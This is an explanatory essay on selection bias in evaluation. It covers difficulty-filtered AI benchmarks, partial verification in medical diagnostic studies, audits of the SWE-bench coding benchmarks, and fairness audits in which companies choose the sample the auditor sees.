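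Once corrected, these questions were also easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them and, according to the same figures, about 24% of the others. The filter would produce this pattern, because it kept a sound question only if it was hard for the models, but could keep an easy one if its key was wrong. Two other explanations are possible. The other questions include many that the experts couldn't settle, some of which may still have wrong keys. The experts also saw the models' answers while making corrections and may have leaned towards them. Audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, described in the next section, also relied partly on models' results.

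### The models used as filters

Keeping only the questions that one model failed lowers that model's score the most. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of the questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. If the models have similar weaknesses and B fails three-quarters of those questions, B scores 25% and still looks better than A. A would score 0% even if it could answer 90% of the pool, so the filter can rank the weaker model first.

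Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 language models and four datasets, using a filtering method called AFLite.

1. They gave the filter model some training on the task and recorded its internal numerical representation of every question.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on random parts of this data.
3. They deleted every test question that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until it found few questions to delete.

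One dataset tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model was used to filter the questions, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter. When a model served as the filter for its own test, it usually fell several places and never rose. Some of the other changes were probably due to chance, since a few questions can reorder models whose scores all lie between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

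Those models were tiny by today's standards, and each experiment used a single filter model. Humanity's Last Exam used models from three companies, which spreads the disadvantage more widely. Its release scores give only weak evidence of an effect on rankings. On questions without images, o1, which was in the filter, scored 7.8%, and o3-mini, which wasn't, scored 13.4%. But o3-mini's lead came almost entirely from mathematics and physics, and o1 did better in chemistry and the humanities. A penalty for being in the filter would probably have affected every subject, so o3-mini may just have been better at mathematics. Grok 2 wasn't in the filter either, but it scored lower than three of the four filter models in the table.

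### Why builders filter anyway

Questions that every strong model can answer don't help an evaluator compare strong models. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy questions, which two models both answer correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which one model answers 60 and the other 50. They score 96% and 95%. The ten-question difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. If the builder replaces the 900 easy questions with 900 more like the 100 hard ones, the test stays the same length, but the scores become 60% and 50%. The gap is now 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

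Questions that are too hard reveal as little about a model's ability as questions that are too easy. In the Rasch model, described earlier for Slovenia's exams, the information that a question gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.03 when p is 97% or 3%. At its release, Humanity's Last Exam therefore gave roughly as little information per question about GPT-4o as a test on which the model scored 97%. It became more useful as newer models began to answer a third or half of the questions correctly.

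Zhai and colleagues measured a score of 40.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions without images, while Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3 at the top of most rankings, so the best score to date may be higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the full exam is now a legacy test, and the firm's overall index uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond instead.

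Wrong keys also limit how high scores can go. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score only about 85%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls this limit the "noise ceiling" and offers HLE-Rolling, a version that the builders keep correcting, for when models reach that ceiling. In the September 2026 update, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a model may score lower on the new version than on the original without being any worse. Selecting for difficulty again could also let in more wrong keys, unless the builders check the new questions more thoroughly than the old ones.

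### Easy questions that some model got wrong

A filter can also select questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote short tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which required nearly every model to fail.

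The researchers then wrote variants of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture, and kept only variants that also caused a failure. This gave 315 families of five questions each. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three out of four people could solve the original question. After a closer check, they removed another 115 of the remaining 251 (46%), mostly because of ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys or variants that had changed the task. So even with very simple questions, the filter let through many faulty ones. The finished benchmark has 136 families of four questions.

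The check seems to have worked. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct, although that model was also one of the models being tested.

The researchers gave each of 18 models six attempts at each question. From these attempts, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each.

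| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models score between 96% and 98% on one attempt, but average only 86% when they must answer a question correctly on all 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly over all questions and attempts, its single-attempt score of 97.8% would mean getting all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly.

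The stricter measure also separates models more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt and by 29.4 on whole families. The margins of error are wider for families, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead still grows from 2.2 to 3.4 times its margin of error.

None of the 18 models was used to filter the questions, and 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting them. This avoids the direct penalty that Phang and colleagues found, but new models may share weaknesses with their predecessors. By the end of collection, the filter included three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's models took the first two places. The filter could have made the questions harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's, but the published scores don't show whether it did.

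Bowman's argument applies to this benchmark too. The 86% was measured on questions chosen because some model had failed them, so it isn't the rate at which the best models complete simple tasks in general. The selection also favours people, because the researchers dropped questions that two or more of the four people got wrong. People answered 80% of the original questions correctly, but 91% of those that remained. Each person tried a question only once, so the data don't measure how consistent people are. If errors were independent, someone who is right 91% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

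## Checking the true answer for only some of the cases

Experts examined every question in Humanity's Last Exam, but checking every case is often too expensive, slow or dangerous. Establishing the true answer for only some cases is called *partial verification*. The problem is best understood in medicine, where researchers judge a diagnostic test by comparing it with a more definitive examination that many patients never have.

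*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) uses published studies to illustrate several reasons why some patients don't get the test that would establish the true answer. When a scan shows possible cancer, a surgeon can take a biopsy from that spot, but when the scan shows nothing, nobody knows where to take one. Angiography can detect a blood clot in the lung, but it is risky enough that doctors now consider it unethical for low-risk patients. In a prostate cancer study, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for the definitive examination didn't have it, for unknown reasons.

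### What the checked cases show

Researchers usually describe a diagnostic test with two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative. The false-negative rate is therefore 100% minus the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them are ill. Doctors then examine everyone who tested positive, but only one in ten of those who tested negative, chosen at random.

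| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill and examined | Healthy and examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 82 | 171 |

The test misses one ill person in five and gives a false alarm to one healthy person in ten. Among the people examined, however, the sensitivity is 80/82, or 98%, and the specificity is 81/171, or 47%, so the test appears to miss almost no ill people and to give a false alarm to more than half of healthy people.

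Two other figures, the *predictive values*, are still correct. About 47% of people who test positive are ill, and about 98% of those who test negative are healthy, whether we count everyone or only those examined. The figures match because we calculate each one among people with the same test result, and the doctors chose whom to examine based only on that result.

A recent study, *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* (Nouri, Bouhalassa and colleagues, 2026), had almost the same distortion. It tested a checklist for a condition in which wear in the neck damages the spinal cord, using 200 patients who had come to clinics mainly with lower back problems. Of the 69 who tested positive, 57 had an MRI scan of the neck, compared with only 26 of the 131 who tested negative. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 29 of the 57 and one of the 26. The paper's abstract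 reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 47.2%, both calculated from the scanned patients alone.

Researchers have often overlooked the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had this bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Weighting by the chance of being checked

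In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a simple correction. Each examined person stands in for the people with the same test result whom nobody examined. If doctors examined one in ten of those who tested negative, each of them counts ten times. In general,

corrected sensitivity = (a/p) / (a/p + c/q)

Here a is the number of ill people found among the positives, p is the share of positives that doctors examined, and c and q are the same quantities for the negatives. In the example, a/p is 80/1, or 80, and c/q is 2/0.1, or 20, so the corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, which is the true figure. Dividing the 81 healthy negatives by q gives 810, which restores the specificity of 90%.

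Nouri and colleagues also report this correction later in their paper. Weighting raises the number of ill patients who tested positive from 29 to about 35, and the number who tested negative from one to about 5. Sensitivity falls to 87.4% and specificity rises to 78.8%. So the checklist probably misses more ill patients, but gives far fewer false alarms, than the abstract suggests.

The same problem arises when researchers check a computer program that searches health records for patients with a particular disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the program flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Researchers then read the full records of 50 flagged patients, of whom 49 have the disease, and 50 unflagged patients, of whom three have it. The raw sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%. But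 each unflagged patient in the sample represents 20 patients, and each flagged one represents only two, so the corrected sensitivity is 98/(98 + 60), or 62%.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that unexamined people would have had the same examination results as examined people with the same test result. Examiners make the same missing-at-random assumption when they equate optional exam questions, and de Groot and colleagues point out that the data can't confirm it for this correction either.

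Suppose the doctors in the first example still examine 83 people who tested negative, but choose those with worrying symptoms and find eight ill people instead of two. The raw sensitivity is 80/88, or 91%. Weighting turns the eight into 80 and gives a sensitivity of 50%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw figure was. (The correction still helps with specificity, which it moves from 45% to 89%.)

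Something like this may have happened in the neck study. The 26 patients who tested negative had their scans for separate clinical reasons, so they may have been more likely to be ill than the other 105. If so, the true sensitivity would be higher than 87%.

If doctors record the symptoms that led them to examine someone, researchers can weight people with and without those symptoms separately. When there are many such reasons, *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) recommends *multiple imputation*, which repeatedly fills in the missing diagnoses with plausible values based on everything known about each patient. Neither method can fully account for unrecorded reasons that the recorded information doesn't reflect. Researchers avoid this problem by planning from the start to examine a random sample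 of the people who test negative, as one study of cervical cancer screening did.

Weighting is also impossible when some group has no chance of being examined, such as patients whose scan shows nothing to biopsy, because it requires dividing by that chance, which is zero.

Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on very few people. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Finding one ill person instead of two among the examined patients who tested negative raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a real study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. If doctors had found one ill woman among those who tested negative, the figure would have been 70%. In the neck study, a second ill patient among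 the 26 would have lowered the sensitivity from 87% to 78%.

A large study can still give an imprecise result if it checks the true answer for only some of its cases. In a simulation by Cronin and Vickers, a screening study of 5,000 people that examined 10% of them was about as precise as a study of 100 people that examined everyone. The number of ill people found among those who tested negative matters most. One heart disease study found 32 such people, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only about three points.

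Published margins of error don't always reflect the uncertainty that comes from checking only a few cases. Bhasin and colleagues give an interval of 55% to 68% for their corrected sensitivity of 62%. But the 62% depends on finding three ill patients among the 50 unflagged patients who were checked, and by their own calculation, the true share of ill people among the unflagged could be from about 2% to 16%. The test would then have missed between 21 and 162 ill patients, and its sensitivity would be between 38% and 82%.

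Some researchers use a weaker examination for cases that don't get the best one. In a study of a test for elbow fractures, patients who tested positive had an X-ray, while those who tested negative were supposed to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days and an X-ray only if they still had certain problems. Staff broke this rule and X-rayed 181 of the patients who tested negative. Using these patients, de Groot and colleagues estimated that the share of negatives without a fracture was lower than the study had reported and below the 97% that doctors wanted. Phone calls can miss small fractures, but staff may also have X-rayed the patients who worried them most, which would make the test look worse than it was.

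### Comparing the clearly ill with the clearly healthy

Researchers can establish the true answer for everyone in a study and still get a misleading result if they recruit only easy cases. This is called *spectrum bias*. It often arises when they recruit patients with a confirmed diagnosis and a separate group of healthy people, instead of testing everyone who comes to a clinic with suspicious symptoms.

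Suppose a test's scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 1.645 or more counts as positive. Severely ill people average 3, mildly ill people 1, and healthy volunteers 0. A study that compares the severely ill with the volunteers finds a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. In a clinic, half of the ill patients have a mild form, and those without the disease have other complaints that raise their average score to 0.5. The test's sensitivity in the clinic is 59% and its specificity is 87%. This kind of selection makes both figures too high, unlike examining mostly positives. Weighting can't correct it, because the study contains no mildly ill people to weight.

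Reviews usually measure such effects with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the odds are 4 to 1 among the ill and 1 to 9 among the healthy, so the ratio is 36. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of tests. Odds ratios were three times as high in evaluations with a separate healthy group as in the others, with a confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.5. For the example test, tripling the odds ratio at the same specificity would raise the reported sensitivity from 80% to 92%.

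Later estimates vary more. Across 31 other meta-analyses, covering 487 studies, the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high when researchers compared severe cases with healthy people, but only five studies had this design, and the interval around the estimate ran from 0.6 to 37. *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012) found that meta-analyses that mixed designs had about three times the odds of rating a test as good, compared with those that included only patients from ordinary practice.

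*Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* compares study designs for a blood test that detects early antibodies to the virus. In studies with separate groups of ill and healthy people, sensitivity averaged 93% and specificity 99.3%. In the other studies, sensitivity averaged 83% and specificity 96.1%, which made the false-positive rate more than five times as high. The studies used different test products, however, so design may not explain the whole gap.

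Sometimes reviewers find little or no effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving out four studies with separate control groups made no material difference to the results. But only five studies remained, with a sensitivity somewhere between 59% and 92%, so the analysis could have missed a sizeable bias. Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024) found effects in both directions in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, which covers laboratory tests for blood clots and related disorders. Studies with doubtful patient selection reported specificity 16 percentage points higher than other studies, but sensitivity 8 points lower. When the researchers compared odds ratios and adjusted for other differences between studies, the effects were no longer statistically significant. A reader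 therefore can't correct an individual study by dividing its odds ratio by three.

The effect of examining mostly positives also doesn't show up in odds ratios. In the first example, the ratio is 36 both for all 1,000 people and for those examined, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out. Reviews that look at sensitivity and specificity separately are more likely to detect the bias. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) reports consistent evidence that partial verification affects results. Across the sources of bias it covers, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

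### Checking the coding tasks that a model fails

Programming benchmarks for AI models have a similar problem. They use automatic tests to check whether each solution works, but these tests sometimes reject a correct solution (a false negative) or pass a wrong one (a false positive). Finding out which solutions really work takes skilled programmers a lot of time.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests its solution must pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks and discarded any task in which even one of them saw a serious flaw. This removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

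The review made the benchmark fairer but narrower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the review selected problems with clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, which are less messy than most programmers' work. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Like a medical study limited to obvious cases, the benchmark may therefore overstate the ability of models that struggle with vague requests.

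Many flaws also survived the review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 of the 500 tasks, namely those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

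- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests only ran if the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

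If the engineers were right, the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 16%, are flawed. It doesn't show that 59% of the whole benchmark is flawed, because tasks with unfair tests are overrepresented among those a model fails, just as questions with wrong answer keys were overrepresented in Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks were flawed too, the total would be 20%. A model that solved every task except the 82 the engineers found flawed would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

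A task that a model solves consistently can still have unfair tests, because the model may be reproducing the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's release notes.

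The selection rule was also poorly suited to finding wrong solutions that passed. Models tend to pass lax tests consistently, so tasks with such tests would rarely have been among the 138. An evaluator who corrects only the unfair failures will therefore overrate a model. Suppose a model passes 375 of the 500 tasks, and reviewers find that 40 of its 125 failed solutions were actually correct. Its score rises from 75% to 83%. But if 30 of the solutions that passed were incomplete, its true score is 77%. Medical studies usually have the opposite gap, because doctors examine the positives and leave most negatives unchecked.

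### An earlier estimate of 5% to 10%

Brand and Denain had reached a much lower figure in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading AI systems could solve, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. Both estimates assume every other task is sound, so they too could leave out flawed tasks that most systems solved.

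Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 59%. The 35% figure comes from 14 invalid tasks out of 40, which gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. The two audits examined different groups of tasks, but tasks that no system could solve should, if anything, contain more flaws than tasks that one model solved inconsistently. More likely, OpenAI's larger teams found more flaws or counted different things as flaws. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still cites its earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

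### SWE-Bench Pro

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

1. An automatic filter looked at each task's instructions and tests and at models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
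2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks.
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. This review found 249 broken tasks.

The 30% estimate lies between the two counts of broken tasks, 27% and 34% of all 731 tasks. Both percentages were calculated as if the 445 unflagged tasks were sound, although neither review examined them. If 10% of those were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. A thorough review of even 50 unflagged tasks, drawn at random, would have given some idea of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

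The table compares the audits of both benchmarks. The last column gives the flaws that reviewers actually found, before any extrapolation.

| Audit | How the tasks were chosen | Tasks examined | Flawed among those examined | Flaws found as a share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, June 2025 | No leading system solved them | 40 of 500 | 35% | 3% |
| Verified, February 2026 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 138 of 500 | 59% | 16% |
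| Pro, agents and a researcher | Automatic filter flagged them | 286 of 731 | 70% | 27% |
| Pro, engineers | Automatic filter flagged them | 286 of 731 | 87% | 34% |

The filter for SWE-Bench Pro could flag a task even if models usually passed it, so this audit also found tests that were too lax. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Because lax tests raise models' scores and unfair tests lower them, an evaluator who knows only that about 30% of the tasks are broken can't tell whether a particular model's score is too high or too low.

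## Audits in which the audited party supplies the sample

Reviewers chose which tasks to examine in the audits of coding benchmarks. A *fairness audit* checks whether a company's decisions treat groups of people alike, and the company may choose which decisions the auditor examines because it holds the records. For example, a lender might give an auditor 400 of its 10,000 loan decisions and describe them as typical.

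*Demographic parity*, a simple measure of fairness, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Suppose the lender approves 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants. The gap is 15 percentage points, and under perfect parity it would be zero. The measure ignores whether applicants could repay a loan, so a gap doesn't prove discrimination.

A random sample of 400 records would contain about 280 men and 120 women, and the gap measured from it would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/280 + 0.45 × 0.55/120), or 5.4 percentage points. If the company picked the records, that calculation no longer applies, and the auditor has to find out whether the supplied records resemble the rest.

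### Comparing the sample with a known proportion

Suppose the auditor knows from another source that 70% of applicants are men. In random samples of 400, the share of men has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points. A common rule flags a sample if its share of men is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, from the known figure. This rule falsely flags 5% of random samples.

If selection raises the chance that a supplied record belongs to a man from 70% to 74%, the share of men exceeds 74.5% in only 41% of samples, so the auditor misses the selection in the other 59%. The table shows how the miss rate trades off against the false alarm rate for the same 4-point shift.

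| False alarms among random samples | Deviation allowed with 400 records | Selection missed with 400 records | Selection missed with 1,600 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 points | 81% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 59% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.8 points | 46% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.9 points | 31% | 1% |

If 90 of 100 lenders send random samples of 400 and the other ten shift the share of men by 4 points, about half of the lenders that the 5% rule flags will be honest. A flagged sample is a reason to ask for more records, not proof of misconduct. The known figure may also come from a different year or a slightly different group of people.

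Checking more attributes raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated attributes at the 5% level will flag 64% of random samples. To bring the false alarm rate back to about 5%, the auditor has to allow a deviation of 6.9 points in the share of men, and will then catch the 4-point shift only 9% of the time.

### Comparing whole distributions

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same source. To use one, the auditor needs a second set that the company didn't choose, such as records donated by applicants, though the applicants who donate may not be typical either.

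For a single number such as income, the auditor can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of each set that falls below every possible income and takes the largest difference. With 400 records in each set, that difference must exceed about 9.6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If the largest difference occurs at an income that 42% of the supplied records and 50% of the second set fall below, the supplied records pass.

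To compare many attributes at once, the auditor can train a program to predict which set a record came from. If the program beats chance on records it wasn't trained on, the sets differ. This can reveal a shortage of young women, for example, even when the overall shares of women and of young people look right.

If the auditor compares the share of men in the sample with the share in another 400 random records, rather than with a known 70%, the chance of detecting the 4-point shift falls from 41% to 24% because the second set adds its own sampling noise.

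If a sample passes the test, it is unlikely to differ greatly from the population in whatever the auditor compared. With 400 records and a known proportion, a 10-point shift in the share of men would almost never pass. But a sample with the right mix of men and women may still contain unrepresentative decisions about each group, and demographic parity depends entirely on those decisions. Auditors rarely have independent approval rates to compare, since with them they could calculate the gap without the sample. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2020), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a deliberately selected subset can pass such comparisons while making decisions look fairer than they are.

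### When selection becomes detectable

Auditors have a better chance of detecting selection if they hold reliable data on what happened to people. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues calculated how much selection an auditor can detect with such data. They assumed that the selection affects the data used to train a prediction model but not the auditor's test data.

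They study *differential sampling bias*, in which selection multiplies the odds of an outcome within some group by a factor Δ. If the true share with the outcome is p, then

share in the selected data = Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

If 40% of a group reoffend and Δ is 2, the selected data will show a reoffending rate of 57%. Including more or fewer people from the group without changing its reoffending rate doesn't count as this kind of bias.

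1. A model trained on the selected data predicts a 57% risk for the group.
2. The auditor compares the predictions with the outcomes in the test data, where 40% reoffended.
3. A program called Bias Scan searches groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as sex, race and age. It scores each group by how much better the outcomes fit if the true odds there are lower than predicted.
4. The auditor reports bias if the highest score exceeds a threshold h.

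The threshold has to allow for the fact that, in a search through many groups, some will look badly treated by chance:

h = 0.202M + 0.523 × z × √M

Here M is the number of different combinations of attributes in the test data, and z sets the false-alarm rate (1.645 for 5%). With 100 combinations, h is about 28.8.

If there is plenty of training data, each test record from the affected group adds an average of log(Δp + 1 − p) − p × log Δ to the score. When p is 40% and Δ is 2, this average is 0.059, so the score reaches 28.8 after about 490 records. The next table gives the number of records needed for other amounts of bias.

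| Δ | Share reoffending in the selected data (true share 40%) | Test records needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 45% | about 4,800 |
| 1.5 | 50% | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 57% | about 490 |
| 3 | 67% | about 190 |

At these sizes, the average score reaches the threshold, so a particular sample could still fall short. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raises the size from 490 to only about 550. Searching 400 combinations of attributes instead of 100 raises it from 490 to about 1,650.

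The threshold doesn't rise with the number of test records, so with enough records the auditor will detect any Δ above 1. The proof assumes that the model correctly learns the patterns in its training data, that this data covers every combination of attributes in the test data, and that no outcome is certain.

### Tests on criminal-justice data

Ravishankar and colleagues tried the method on records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Journalists at ProPublica had compiled the records to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers audited their own models rather than COMPAS. They trained these models to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years, after deliberately over-sampling reoffenders among either women or white women in the training data. They kept a random 20% of the records unaltered for the audit.

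When the bias affected all women, Bias Scan identified almost exactly the right group once Δ was well above the predicted threshold. When it affected only white women, the result depended on the model. With a random forest, which can learn combinations of attributes, the overlap between the detected group and the true one reached about 90%.

With logistic regression, the overlap stayed around 40% even when the bias was very strong. The model had no term for the combination of being white and female, so it learned smaller biases against all women and all white people. Adding that term solved the problem. An auditor who sees only a model's predictions may therefore misidentify the groups targeted by the bias if the model is too simple.

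The second experiment used data on 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 of people they suspected of carrying a weapon. The researchers estimated how likely the police were to find a weapon from the circumstances of each stop. The police would have recovered 46% of the weapons if they had made only the 4.8% of stops with at least a 10% chance of finding one. In those stops, 23% of the people were neither Black nor Hispanic, compared with 9% in all stops.

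The researchers trained a model on half the stops to predict whether the person stopped was Black, and tested it on the higher-probability stops in the other half. Bias Scan picked out people under 70 in every borough except the Bronx. In this group, the odds that a stopped person was Black were 2.7 times as high in the full data as in the higher-probability stops. Bias Scan found the same group when the training data included only 10% of the low-probability stops.

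The scores were about 16% lower than the theory predicted. But the researchers assumed that the group Bias Scan found was the truly affected one, so this experiment can't show whether Bias Scan finds the right group. The higher-probability stops were also biased, because they still reflected where the police chose to patrol.

Both experiments relied on a reference that the selection hadn't affected. If a company supplied test data selected in the same way as its training data, the predictions would match the outcomes and Bias Scan would detect nothing.

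### Using facts the auditor already holds

An auditor can also write the test cases and run them through the company's system, but the company might give the auditor different answers from those it gives users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has independently collected cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and about as accurate as an honest system's would be. Changing answers to make them look fair usually introduces mistakes, so too many mistakes suggest that the company may have changed its answers for the audit.

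Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this works only if the auditor keeps the data private. A company that knows exactly which answers the auditor will find plausible can always choose some that are also fair.

Even private data may not help. If the known correct answers already satisfy demographic parity, making the company's answers fair moves them no further from the truth, and the auditor in the model detects nothing. Detection gets easier as fair answers lie further from the correct ones, relative to the error the auditor tolerates. Suppose that distance is a tenth of the tolerance, and that every set of honest answers within the tolerance is equally likely. The auditor then detects about 20% of manipulated answers with 100 cases and 98% with 1,000. (The published formula subtracts a term that the geometry requires it to add, and can give probabilities above 1. These figures use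 the corrected sign.)

This calculation is optimistic because, with many cases, almost all the honest systems in the model make nearly as many errors as the auditor tolerates, so even a small change pushes them over the limit. A real system may be much more accurate than the limit requires, in which case some of its answers could be altered without pushing it over.

The experiments were less encouraging. They used US census data on employment in Minnesota, with race as the protected attribute, and photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. A company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between groups if nobody checked its accuracy. With the accuracy check, the hidden gap shrank to zero as the number of cases rose towards 5,000, but only when the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling. In the other three comparisons, the company could still hide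 part of the gap.

Smiles are easy to judge, so honest systems have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit on errors. Honest systems' error rates differ more on harder tasks. The researchers set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. A real auditor who did this would wrongly flag an honest company whose model was slightly worse, but a looser limit would leave more room for manipulation.

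An auditor's own sample can also help check a company's claims about its full data, such as how many different values it contains. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) examines how to do this without revealing private information about the people in the sample. Both the auditor's questions and the final verdict can leak this information to the company.

### Who supplies the data under current rules

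New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. These audits normally use historical data, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines as data collected while an employer used the tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department says in its guidance that the law has "no specific requirement" on whether employers may limit this data, for example to certain time periods. The published summary must explain what data the audit used. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor can use test data, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that the summary must then explain why and say where the data came from.

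Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring, assess their own compliance without an outside body (European Commission, *Article 43*). They therefore choose their own test data, although the Act sets quality standards for it. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left this rule unchanged.

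Some systems, including certain biometric ones, need an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives assessors full access to the training, validation and testing data where their work requires it. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out their own. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives public authorities similar access. But these rights cover the data used to develop a system, and to measure demographic parity at a bank that uses the system, an auditor would need the bank's own decisions.

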